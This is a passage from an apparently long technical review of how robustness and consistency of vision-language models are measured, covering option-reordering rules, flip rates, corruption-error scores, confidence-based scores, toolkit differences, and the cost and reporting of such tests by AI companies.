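Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2025), in *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, tested both kinds of change on the same questions. The models were LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters, and MM-CoT, a much smaller model that writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Both had been trained on ScienceQA, the collection of school science questions from which the test was drawn. The French paper appeared at a workshop in Nantes in 2026, but a conference had accepted the work for 2025, and both models are older than that.

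The researchers tried every possible order of the options: two orders for two options, six for three and 24 for four. They also used ChatGPT-3.5 to write five rewordings of each question and checked these by hand.

| | LLaVA | MM-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all orders | 91.5% | 91.0% |
| Consistency, all orders | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Average accuracy, rewordings | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Consistency, rewordings | 87.5% | 91.8% |

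The paper's text defines consistency as the average share of altered versions that get the same answer as the original, but one of its diagrams gives a question zero if any answer differs. The published accuracies for consistent and inconsistent questions combine to give the overall accuracy only under the diagram's definition, so the 89.1% is almost certainly the share of questions that LLaVA answered the same way in every order.

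By the same figures, LLaVA answered about 86% of the questions correctly in every order, and MM-CoT about 88%. LLaVA was half a percentage point ahead on average accuracy, so requiring a correct answer in every order would have put MM-CoT ahead.

On three-option questions, which have five alternative orders and five rewordings each, reordering made LLaVA and MM-CoT less consistent than rewording did. LLaVA was consistent on 74.2% of these questions after reordering and 87.1% after rewording, and MM-CoT on 88.4% and 92.8%. Quan and colleagues observe lower consistency after rewording overall, and suggest that understanding varied wording is harder. But more than half of the questions have two options, and these have only one alternative order and five rewordings, so rewording has more chances to produce an inconsistent answer.

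Many ScienceQA questions have no image, and LLaVA was more consistent on those when the options were reordered (91.9% against 86.5%). A test with an image for every question might therefore have shown more inconsistency.

### Who uses the rule, and why

Some recent papers still follow the MMBench rule. *OnceSelect* (2026) reports MMBench results under the strict rule and warns readers not to compare them with single-order scores. *VGenST-Bench* applied the rule to GPT-5.4 and even to its human participants. Other papers have gone back to asking each question once. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) keeps each benchmark's original order and calls this "the standard protocol". In a check on a jigsaw task, reversing the options raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by nine points and cut a smaller model's lead over it by more than two-thirds.

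Evaluation toolkits, the programs researchers use to run benchmarks, also differ. OpenCompass' *CircularEval* guide explains how to add the rule to other datasets, using either four rotations or all 24 orders of the options. OpenCompass reports the strict score alongside average accuracy and a score that requires right answers in only a chosen number of those orders.

EvalScope's *MMBench* documentation mentions CircularEval but lists only plain accuracy, over 4,329 items in each language. MMBench has roughly 1,290 development questions, so these items probably include the rotated copies. If the toolkit simply averages over them, a model that always picks "A" would score about 30% instead of the zero it would get under CircularEval. Two papers can therefore both report "MMBench accuracy" but calculate it differently.

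Liu and colleagues give three reasons for the rule: guessing inflates single-pass scores, models tend to pick certain letters, and the extra computation is modest. The test runs at most one pass per option and stops at the first error. On four-option questions, a random guesser needs only 1.33 passes on average, but a model that is always right needs all four, so stopping early saves fewer passes as models improve.

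Cai and colleagues also cite cost as their reason for mostly using a single pass, in a study that consumed over ten billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). They add that the rule left the ranking broadly unchanged, but their evidence is the three sizes of GPT-5 in the table above, which almost any reasonable score would put in the same order. The reversals among the early MMBench models and in the French study are a reason to doubt that a single pass is always enough to rank models.

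To correct for guessing, Cai and colleagues rescale accuracy so that random choice scores zero:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for random guessing lowers GPT-5's score on four-option questions in the main test from 40.1% to 20.1%. The correction needs no extra runs, but it doesn't show whether a model prefers the first option.

Two other reasons may explain the rule's adoption, though this is an inference. First, reordering the options normally keeps the question's meaning and its right answer, so nobody has to write new items or pay annotators to check them, as Shah and colleagues did for rewordings. Second, the rule is built into the benchmark's own scorer. Liu and colleagues keep the test answers secret, so anyone who wants a test score has to submit predictions to their server, as *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*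 (2023) did.

The second reason is probably more important. Cai and colleagues made an exception to their single-pass policy only for CoreCognition, because the original paper had averaged over rotations and they wanted comparable results. *On the Limits of Scale* likewise says it did not reorder the options so that its results would be comparable with earlier published ones.

### Where reordering fails or does not apply

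Some options can't move without changing their meaning. One of MMBench's sample questions asks what will happen next to a motorcycle, and option D is "both A,B, and C". After one rotation, this option moves to C and refers to itself. "None of the above" has a similar problem unless it comes last. If a question asks about a diagram with parts labelled A to D, the option "B" may end up beside the letter A, and a model that names the right part can still be marked wrong. A program could find most such options by searching for a few phrases and single letters, and keep them in place.

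The rule also gets stricter as the number of options grows. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark about Japanese comics, has tasks with up to seven options, and a model must answer a seven-option question correctly in all seven rotations. For questions with more than four options, *MangaUB* therefore adds a score based on the model's most frequent answer across the rotations.

The MMBench rule doesn't apply to free-form answers, because there are no options to rotate when, for example, someone photographs a bus and asks for its number. A good MMBench score is weak evidence of how consistent the reply will be, since Fan and colleagues found that results can change with the form of the answer.

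## How the robustness scores compare

The MMBench rule, the flip rate and the corruption scores count different things and need different data, although researchers present them all as measures of robustness or consistency.

| Score | What the test changes | Right response | What the score counts | Correct answers needed? | Training data needed? | No-image run needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
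| NaturalBench group score | Image and question, in sets of four | Answer changes between the images | Sets with all four answers right | Yes | No | No |
| VQA-CP accuracy | How often each answer is correct | Each question keeps its own answer | Right answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| GQA-OOD tail accuracy | Nothing, but rarer answers go into a separate group | Each question keeps its own answer | Right answers in that group | Yes | Only to interpret it | No |
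| Consensus score | Question wording | Same answer | Sets of k wordings with every answer right | Yes | No | No |
| MM-R3 consistency | Question wording or image style | Same answer | Pairs of answers with similar meanings | No | No | No |
| Flip rate | Image or wording, slightly | Same answer | Changed answers | No | No | No |
| Items affected | Image or wording, slightly | Same answer | Items with at least one changed answer | No | No | No |
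| MMBench rule | Order of the options | Same option under a new letter | Questions right in every order | Yes | No | No |
| Mean corruption error (mCE) | Image quality | Same answer, if the evidence is still visible | Errors relative to a reference model's | Yes | No | No |
| Relative corruption error (RCE) | Image quality | Same answer, if the evidence is still visible | Accuracy drop as a share of visual gain | Yes | No | Yes |

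A company could calculate the flip rate on its own users' photographs without knowing the right answers, although somebody would still have to check that the changes didn't alter those answers. VQA-CP is the hardest of these tests to apply to a current VLM, because its result means little unless the model was trained on the matching training set.

### Two models and five verdicts

Even scores calculated from the same test can rank models differently for robustness. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions three times, once with clear photographs, once with blurred ones and once with none.

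| | Model A | Model B | More robust by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with clear photographs | 90 | 70 | |
| Right with blurred photographs | 80 | 63 | |
| Right without photographs | 40 | 40 | |
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 7 points | B |
| Drop as a share of clear accuracy | 11% | 10% | B |
| Drop as a share of visual gain | 20% | 23% | A |
| Errors with blurred photographs | 20 | 37 | A |
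| Rise in errors as a share of clear errors | 100% | 23% | B |

A is the better choice for blurred photographs because it answers 17 more of them correctly. B has the smaller drop partly because its photographs added only 30 right answers to the 40 it could get by guessing, so blurring them could remove fewer. The measure in the last row penalizes A for making so few errors to begin with, as does Ishmam and colleagues' combined score.

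A reader who has the three accuracies can work out every other row, but not the flip rate, which needs the individual answers.

### The disagreement in VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues published both corruption scores, where lower is better, for nine models. On MMMU-Pro, the two scores give very different rankings.

| MMMU-Pro | Accuracy on unaltered images | Visual gain (points) | Mean RCE (rank) | mCE (rank) |
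|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 7.1 | −6.8% (1) | 98.9% (6) |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 7.4 | 1.0% (2) | 100.0% (7=) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2% | 11.4 | 4.7% (3) | 95.0% (5) |
| Molmo2-4B | 31.8% | 12.0 | 4.9% (4) | 100.0% (7=) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0% | 15.1 | 5.2% (5) | 85.0% (1) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.3% | 12.3 | 11.6% (6) | 93.1% (4) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7% | 17.0 | 12.1% (7) | 89.0% (2) |
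| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0% | 14.2 | 16.5% (8) | 89.1% (3) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.0% | 10.8 | 24.2% (9) | 101.1% (9) |

Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first for robustness by mean RCE but sixth by mCE. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.18 across all nine models and −0.69 without Gemma, which is last on both. On MMBench, where the images matter much more, the correlation is 0.87.

mCE and RCE rank the models differently on MMMU-Pro because mCE depends on how many errors a model makes, while RCE depends on how many more it makes when the image is damaged. The five models with the lowest mCE are also the five most accurate on unaltered images. Qwen3-VL-4B has the second-lowest accuracy on unaltered images, and its accuracy hardly changes when they are damaged. Dividing by visual gain does not cause the disagreement, because multiplying each model's mean RCE by its visual gain gives its average accuracy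 drop in points, and ranking the models by that drop gives the same order as ranking them by mean RCE.

Saxena and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They write that models with a high visual gain but moderate accuracy, such as InternVL3.5, do better on RCE than on mCE. On MMMU-Pro, however, all three InternVL3.5 models do worse on RCE. They also recommend mCE for ranking models by robustness, even though mCE mostly follows ordinary accuracy here too.

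### Dividing by a small visual gain

The division doesn't change the order here, but it makes the size of the RCE unreliable when the visual gain is small. Clean accuracy is part of both the drop and the visual gain, so a clean score that is too low by chance lowers both. Suppose two models have a true RCE of 20%. One scores 90% clean, 80% damaged and 40% without images, and the other scores 32%, 30.6% and 25%. If both clean scores come out two points too low, the first model's RCE becomes 8/48, or 17%, and the second's becomes −0.6/5, or −12%, which wrongly implies that the damage improved accuracy.

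This may be why Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher with damaged images than with clean ones in 74.4% of the 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues take its negative average to confirm that the model barely uses the images on this benchmark, but barely using them would by itself explain only an average near zero.

The visual gain is also uncertain. If the sample has 324 questions, as seems likely from the published percentages, the 95% margin of error on Qwen3-VL-4B's 7.1-point gain is at least 2.8 points. That minimum assumes that every question the model answered correctly without the image was also answered correctly with it. If the two sets of correct answers overlapped only by chance, the margin would be almost seven points, about as large as the gain.

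Saxena and colleagues point out that every visual gain in their study is above seven points, so they never divide by zero. But a seven-point gain measured on a few hundred questions is too uncertain to divide by. Reporting the drop and the visual gain separately would avoid the problem.

### Three choices hidden in a combined score

Combining results from many alterations into one number means choosing between the average and the worst case. Qwen3-VL-4B has the best average RCE on MMMU-Pro, but its highest RCE in any single setting is 104%, the worst of the nine. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B has the third-best average and the largest single drop. The average is appropriate if a user will encounter all the alterations about equally often. The worst case matters more if the user's software applies one particular alteration, such as enlargement, to every picture. The worst case also tends to be overstated,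 because the largest of 133 measured drops has probably been inflated by chance.

The weight of each alteration in an average usually depends on how the researchers happened to list the alterations. Mean RCE averages over 133 settings, so the seven on/off changes, such as mirroring, make up 5% of it. mCE averages over 49 types of change, and the same seven make up 14%. Ten of the 49 types alter colour or tone and only four add noise, although nobody has shown that users' photographs have colour faults more than twice as often as noise. Adding several more harmless colour changes would improve every model's average without changing the models.

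The number of variants per item affects any score that depends on all of them. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the share of items affected is 5% with one variant, 23% with five and 40% with ten. In practice the rise is slower, because changes cluster on certain items. The consensus score avoids this problem by fixing the number of wordings that must all be answered correctly. CS(2) from four wordings is comparable with CS(2) from ten if the wordings are equally difficult.

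### A constant answer is perfectly consistent

A program that answers "yes" to every question has a flip rate of zero, and no rewording or blur can lower its accuracy. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, its accuracy is 50%, as is its consensus score for every k. Its RCE is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Only tests in which the right answer changes, such as NaturalBench, show that the program is useless.

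Real models can come close to this, as SlideChat did on the pathology questions. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy alongside consistency, plus either visual gain or results on balanced pairs, because a model can be both consistent and fairly accurate by relying on its language priors.

### The Robustness Alignment Score

All the scores above depend only on the final answer, so they miss a model that keeps its answer but becomes much less sure of it. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, proposed a score that also uses the probability a model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. It starts from two quantities, calculated for the clean image and again for the damaged one:

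S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

C = |1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus the highest p|

Here pₖ is the probability of option k, and K is the number of options. S is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all the options are equally likely. C is low for a confident right answer and high for a confident wrong one. ΔS and ΔC are the changes from the clean image to the damaged one, and the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is

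RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊

[x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term adds a penalty if C gets worse while the model becomes more certain, and the third takes away some credit if C improves while the model becomes less certain. Higher scores are better.

Suppose a model gives a wrong option 50% probability on the clean image and 90% on the blurred one, with the rest split equally among three other options. Accuracy doesn't change, since the answer is wrong both times. But C rises by 0.4 and S falls by about 0.58, so the RAS is −0.4 − 0.4 × 0.58, or about −0.63.

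Sui and colleagues calculated the score on BENCH-C, a set of 849 questions from six existing benchmarks. They damaged each image in 19 ways at five levels. To choose the questions, they ran three small VLMs on about 4,000 candidates and favoured those whose answers varied most between levels of damage, while keeping the subjects diverse. The losses on BENCH-C are therefore larger than on ordinary questions, and Sui and colleagues warn against reading them as natural failure rates.

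| BENCH-C, 13 models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy change in points (rank) | RAS (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | −4.9 (3) | −0.049 (1) |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | −4.1 (2) | −0.057 (2) |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | −4.0 (1) | −0.058 (3) |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4% | −8.9 (9) | −0.088 (9) |
| Idefics3 | 56.1% | −9.4 (10) | −0.101 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7% | −11.5 (13) | −0.118 (13) |

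The paper stresses that Qwen2.5-VL is the most accurate of the 13 models on damaged images but ranks last by RAS. It also ranks last by the plain accuracy drop. No model moves more than two places between the two rankings, and their correlation is 0.96, so RAS adds very little to the accuracy drop as a way to rank models.

A breakdown by result shows why.

| Clean → damaged | Share of cases | Average RAS | Contribution to overall RAS |
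|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 | −0.009 |

About four-fifths of the overall score of −0.080 comes from answers that changed between right and wrong, which accuracy already measures. The other fifth is new information that may be more useful for diagnosing one model than for ranking several. For example, DeepSeek-VL2-Small and Idefics3 lost similar amounts of accuracy, but DeepSeek's uncertainty rose by more than twice as much. Software that passes uncertain answers to a person would probably catch more of DeepSeek's new mistakes than Idefics3's.

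Sui and colleagues describe C as a measure of calibration, which normally means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But C can reward overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 70% of blurred questions. If it gives every answer 70% confidence, its average C is 0.42. If it gives every answer 100% confidence, its average C is 0.30, which counts as better. Squaring each difference before averaging would fix this, because the calibrated model would then score 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30.

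Like the consistency measures, RAS can give a good score to a program that ignores its input. A program that always picks option A with the same probabilities would have an RAS of 0 and rank ahead of all 13 models.

Option probabilities are often unavailable for closed models. Sui and colleagues suggest estimating them by asking the same question repeatedly with random sampling turned on and counting how often each option comes up. On Qwen3-VL-Plus, counting gave an RAS of −0.036 and the real probabilities gave −0.037. The match is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one model and one type of damage.

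### Latent-knowledge stability

Shi and colleagues look further inside the model with two scores, the margin retention score (MRS) and knowledge support-structure stability (KSS). Their benchmark, MMStableBench, covers 19,452 facts about species and landmarks. Each fact is presented as a four-option question in six versions: the original, a paraphrase, a closer photograph, a more distant photograph, a new order of options and a translation.

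MRS estimates how much of the first answer's lead over the other options survives a change of version. The researchers take the model's internal signals at three layers and measure how they differ between the two versions. They then use gradients, which show how sensitive the option scores are to each signal, to estimate what the difference does to the lead:

MRS = 1 / (1 + share of the lead lost, averaged over the three layers)

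The share lost is calculated for the rival option that closes the largest fraction of its original gap, and a wider lead counts as no loss. If the right answer leads by 4 and the estimated lead falls to 3 at every layer, the share lost is 0.25 and the MRS is 0.8. If the whole lead disappears, the MRS is 0.5. MRS doesn't require the first answer to be correct, so a model gets a high score if its lead for a wrong answer barely shrinks.

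KSS applies only when the first answer is correct. It divides the signals at each layer into 64 blocks and estimates how much each block supports the correct answer over its strongest rival. It then measures how far the support in the two versions overlaps:

KSS = 2 × Σ min(dₐ, dₜ) / (Σ dₐ + Σ dₜ)

Here dₐ and dₜ are a block's support in the original and the altered version, and the sums run over all the blocks. Suppose three blocks have support of 6, 3 and 1 in the original and 3, 3 and 4 in the altered version. Each version totals 10, but only 7 overlaps, so the KSS is 14/20, or 0.7. The final score is the average over the layers.

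| | Accuracy | MRS | KSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 68.1% | 0.890 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% | 0.946 | 0.901 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.4% | 0.927 | 0.921 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 65.9% | 0.770 | 0.913 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 87.0% | 0.967 | 0.930 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.1% | 0.761 | 0.806 |

A model with one billion parameters and one with 38 billion have nearly the same KSS, though their accuracy differs by 21 points. Each model's KSS covers only the questions it got right, but this difference in questions does not explain the pattern, because the ranking barely changed when Shi and colleagues used only the 6,372 questions that all 15 models had answered correctly.

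Among altered inputs that a model still answered correctly, 12.4% of those in the top quarter by MRS were in the bottom quarter by KSS. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model's answer can stay firm while the internal support for it shifts. But the figure would be 25% if the two scores were unrelated, so it also shows that they usually agree.

The researchers tested whether the scores add information beyond confidence by using them to separate changed answers from unchanged ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen changed answer gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 50%. Across four models, adding MRS to the original lead and the type of change raised the AUROC from 81.4% to 88.6%. However, calculating MRS requires running the altered question, and anyone who has done that can check directly whether the answer changed.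 KSS added little to MRS in a similar test, with a gain of 0.47 points on four models and 0.07 on all 15.

In a more useful experiment, Shi and colleagues averaged each question's stability score over four of the altered versions and checked accuracy on the fifth. With questions ranked by MRS, DeepSeek-VL-7B was 18.0 points more accurate on the most stable quarter than on the least stable quarter. With KSS, the gap was 13.5 points, and its average over all 15 models was only 5.1 points. A simpler predictor, which requires no gradients, would be the number of those four versions on which the answer changed. Unless MRS or KSS predicts accuracy clearly better than that count, there is little reason to prefer either for deciding which answers to trust.

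Outside researchers can't calculate either score for a closed model, whereas repeated answers are enough to estimate its RAS.

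## Why these tests are not routinely reported

Computing a flip rate or an accuracy drop requires only a model's answers, so a company could report one with its other results whenever it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, has tables with 40 rows of test results, none of them for altered images or reworded questions.

At least four of them depend on images, but they differ greatly from everyday questions about photographs. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer, ScreenSpot-Pro whether it can locate buttons and icons in screenshots, and OpenScore String Quartets whether it can read sheet music. BenchCAD covers computer-aided design. A launch page includes only selected results, so OpenAI may run robustness tests that it does not report there.

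Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with the model, comes closer to a robustness test. According to *Section 6*, a third-party online summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Anthropic therefore also tested its models on "remixed" items that it had kept out of training. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the remixes, and the other models also did slightly better on the remixes.

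If the remixes are as hard as the originals, memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the high score. But the result is weak evidence of robustness, because two averages don't show how many individual answers changed. The difference between the averages is also smaller than the difference between two results on the original benchmark, one of which is Mythos Preview's 86.1% in the main table in *Section 6*.

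### Toolkits and common suites

When Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote their stability study in 2025, the evaluation toolkit VLMEvalKit supported 224 models and 114 image benchmarks. They got all four of their question sets through it, including NaturalBench, so its balanced image pairs are as easy to get as an ordinary benchmark. But they made the shifts, crops and rewordings themselves.

Adding a shift or a blur to a toolkit should not be difficult, because the program only has to edit each image before sending it. But pairing 114 benchmarks with the 133 altered settings of VLM-RobustBench gives more than 15,000 combinations, and somebody has to choose which ones everyone will run.

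CARETS, a 2022 test suite for VQA, offered one such choice. It systematically changes questions, for example by adding a negation or replacing a word with a more general one, and hides parts of the image irrelevant to the question. VHELM, the vision edition of Stanford University's HELM evaluation, is much broader. Robustness is one of the nine aspects it covers, along with others such as bias and multilingual ability.

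The studies described so far do not generally build on either suite. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention CARETS but devised their own changes because they wanted milder ones that preserve the picture's content. Saxena and colleagues mention neither suite in their review of earlier work.

### Checking that the answer still holds

Applying the 133 altered settings of VLM-RobustBench to 1,401 questions produces 186,333 items. If a person needs 20 seconds to decide whether the original answer still fits, checking every item would take about 1,035 hours. Checking a sample of 100 items per setting would take 74 hours and would be enough to detect any setting that makes a tenth of the original answers wrong. This work is needed only once, since the same checked items can be used to test every model.

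Quality control can remove a large part of a dataset. For Scale AI's *VISTA*, a benchmark of free-form questions about images, 148 contributors produced 1,200 tasks, but only 758 (63%) passed the checks. Common reasons for rejection included ambiguous prompts and faulty reference answers. These tasks were new, and creating a new task leaves more room for mistakes than slightly blurring the image in an existing one.

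Anthropic had a similar problem with MMMU-Pro. It found many of the benchmark's images in its training data, through textbooks and homework sites, and according to *Section 6* it left MMMU-Pro out of the Mythos Preview card because variants of equal difficulty were hard to construct. A memorisation test needs such variants, because otherwise a lower score might only mean that the new questions are harder. A blur test doesn't need them, because it measures how much harder the blur makes the questions. So although Anthropic's problem is a reason not to rewrite university problems, it is a poor reason not to edit their images.

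A program could do some of the checking. It could exclude colour questions before it inverts the colours, and questions containing "left" or "right" before it mirrors the image. In ScreenSpot-Pro the correct answer is a location in the image, so the program would have to update that location whenever an alteration moved it.

### Different versions, graders and settings

Even when the images and questions are unaltered, companies do not always run the same version of a test. In the footnotes to its tables, OpenAI explains that Claude's BenchCAD scores reflect three modifications to the test, which Anthropic describes in its system card. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI instead gave Claude's scores under the official settings, without Anthropic's changes to tasks and grading. If each company used its own version of a test to measure how far its score drops when images are blurred, a difference of two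 or three points between their drops would mean very little.

Grading also introduces errors. Anthropic used a language model to mark its image tests and replaced it with a newer one after formatting failures. If a grader marks a random 2% of answers wrongly, its marks for the original and altered items will differ in about 3.9% of cases (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), even when the VLM gives the same answer to both. The open models in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study had flip rates of 4% to 9%, so a small grading error could produce a false flip rate close to the low end of that range.

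Scale AI uses three language models as judges and takes a majority vote. If each were wrong 2% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 0.12% of the time. But language models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

Rosenfeld and colleagues could turn off random word choice in the open models, but users of some new closed models no longer can. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers to leave out "temperature", the setting that controls this randomness, when they use Claude Fable 5.2, and the model always reasons before it answers. To measure a flip rate for such a model, researchers therefore have to run the unaltered items twice to see how often answers change by chance.

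Tools also make scores harder to compare. Tools for cropping and editing images raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview from 79.5% to 92.8%. A model with these tools could turn an upside-down photograph the right way up before answering, so its score on flipped pictures would partly measure how well it uses tools. That may be what a customer wants to know, but the score would not be comparable with that of a model that had to answer directly.

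### No common scale of damage

ImageNet-C gave researchers a shared list of corruptions, but studies of VLMs don't all use its severity levels. Ishmam and colleagues used five levels. Saxena and colleagues used three, and chose their own even for corruptions taken from ImageNet-C. Noise labelled "high" in one study may therefore be "mid" in another.

The size of the reported drop depends largely on the severity level chosen. On MMBench, the average relative corruption error in VLM-RobustBench was 1.6% at low severity and 9.7% at high severity, or roughly 0.7 and 4.5 points of accuracy. A company that chose its own levels could report any drop between these and accurately describe it as the effect of image damage.

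A published program with fixed settings would solve most of this. Saxena and colleagues fix the random seed for each picture, so every model receives the same noise, and they plan to release their toolkit. Other researchers could then cite a particular file instead of using the word "high".

The usual lists of corruptions also suit photographs better than the images in the benchmarks reported at recent model launches. Screenshots vary in window size, zoom level and colour theme rather than in fog or camera shake. VLM-RobustBench includes alterations similar to some of these, such as enlargement and inverted colours. However, Saxena and colleagues applied them to MMBench and MMMU-Pro, where a large drop in accuracy may not predict well how often a model will click the wrong button.

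### What a full test costs

VLM-RobustBench needs 135 runs per model: the 133 altered settings, one run on the original images and one without images. With 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, that makes

135 × (869 + 532) = 189,135 queries

against 1,401 for one clean pass. The cost in money depends mainly on how much the model writes. The estimates below use the launch prices of GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and assume 1,200 input tokens per query, mostly for the image.

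| Type of answer | Output tokens per query | One clean pass | All 135 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 10 | $18 | $2,400 |
| Letter after reasoning | 2,000 | $157 | $21,200 |

Even $21,200 is a negligible expense for a company that trains such models, but it is a serious one for a university group that wants to compare ten of them, and repeat runs would add to it. Prices are falling. At the batch rates TecAdmin lists for Claude Fable 5.2, the larger job would cost about $8,500.

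Free-form answers take more work to mark. VISTA has 758 tasks, and Scale AI runs each evaluation three times. With 135 versions of every task, a model would write 306,990 answers, and the three judges would make 920,970 decisions about overall correctness before starting the more detailed marking questions. Computer tasks take longer still. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, so running 135 versions of a single task one after another would take 90 hours.

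Saxena and colleagues sampled 869 items, a fifth of MMBench, and these probably include several copies of some questions. A fifth of the benchmark's roughly 1,290 development questions would be only 258. A fifth of the 4,329-item version, which probably includes copies with the options rotated, would be 866, close to the number sampled. If the sample does include copies, it covers about 670 different questions, and its margins of error are wider than a sample of 869 would normally give.

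Testing fewer alterations would be better than testing fewer questions. The large failures in VLM-RobustBench were mostly the same for every model, led by strong upsampling and elastic distortion, so a few settings should catch most of them. Eight runs might cover the original items twice, the questions without images, a small shift, mild glass blur, enlargement, strong noise and one rewording. On the same 1,401 questions, these runs would take 11,208 queries, or 6% of the full test. With five times as many questions, they would still take less than a third of the full test's queries, and the margins of error would shrink by more than half.

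A short list can miss a weakness that nobody expects. Few people would have included mild glass blur, for example, before Saxena and colleagues tested it. An occasional full test, perhaps one for each new family of models, could keep the list up to date.

### Benchmarks that companies soon drop

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed three image benchmarks: MMMU-Pro, CharXiv Reasoning and LAB-Bench FigQA, which uses figures from biology papers. The April card for Mythos Preview omitted MMMU-Pro and included ScreenSpot-Pro.

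OpenAI has also changed which benchmarks it reports. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2 scored 88.7% on CharXiv Reasoning, a test of chart reading (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nine months later, its tables for GPT-6 Astra did not include that benchmark. Outside evaluators can be slower to drop a benchmark. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about the summer 2026 release of Claude Opus 5, still lists MMMU-Pro among the tests on which that model came first.

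Researchers who spend a year rewording and checking one benchmark's questions may therefore finish after companies have dropped it. Their results on particular models become outdated even sooner. TecAdmin lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November 2026.

This problem affects some robustness tests much more than others. Researchers can apply a program that shifts or blurs pictures to a new benchmark within a day, although someone still has to check a sample of the results. But the 121,512 rewordings that Shah and colleagues collected for VQA v2 work only with that benchmark.

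Altering the images can also keep an old benchmark useful for longer. The nine models in the main comparison of VLM-RobustBench scored between 85.3% and 90.7% on the original MMBench images, which makes them hard to tell apart. They scored about 30 points lower on strongly enlarged images. But nearly all of them lost a similar amount, so the lower scores may not separate the models usefully.

### Training for the test

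Companies that care about a published robustness score will train for it, as researchers did with VQA-CP. Saxena and colleagues recommend that developers train their models with resampled, warped, flipped and blurred images, and that benchmarks report separate scores for clean, flipped and resampled images. Developers who follow the first recommendation would then be training on both of the changes the benchmark tests, flipping and resampling.

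Training a model on the kinds of image changes used in the test is legitimate, and it would benefit anyone whose software enlarges pictures. But the score would then measure how well the model handles familiar changes, and a customer whose pictures have some other fault could easily overestimate how well the model would handle them.

Testers could keep part of the list secret or draw the strength of each alteration at random. They could also keep the questions secret, as Scale AI does with VISTA. It intends to release the data only when models have improved significantly. But outsiders can't produce altered versions of a secret test, so only its owner could measure robustness on it.

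### Reasons to leave out a lower number

Launch tables usually show a model's best scores. OpenAI notes under its tables for Astra that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that each row uses the amount of reasoning that produced the highest score. A worst-case drop, by contrast, measures how far the score falls under the most harmful condition.

Still, companies do publish some results in which a competitor scores higher. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, an exam of difficult expert questions, and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench.

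OpenAI also reported a lower score alongside a high one that readers might have doubted. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that test, compared with 5.5% for OpenAI's previous model.

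In all three cases, companies plausibly care more about how a score compares with rivals' scores than about how high it is. Rivals run Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench anyway, so leaving out a row would conceal little. The 39.0% looks good beside 5.5%. A company that published its accuracy on blurred photographs today would have no rival figures to put beside it, and readers would see only a drop in accuracy. If this explanation is right, the first company to publish takes most of the risk, and an outside evaluator could remove that risk by testing every company's models in the same week.

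A result on a different kind of consistency supports this. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's strict score for its November model on AA-AnalystAgent, a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis that uses real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have been right about 91% of the time on a single attempt (0.625 to the power of one-fifth). The true single-attempt figure is probably lower than 91%, since some questions are hard every time, but it can't be below 62.5% and is almost certainly above it.

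OpenAI was thus willing to publish a score that counts a question as failed if any of five attempts at it fails. This suggests that companies will accept a stricter score when somebody else runs the benchmark. The score does not measure robustness to altered input, because the questions were the same on every attempt.

### The case for harder clean tests

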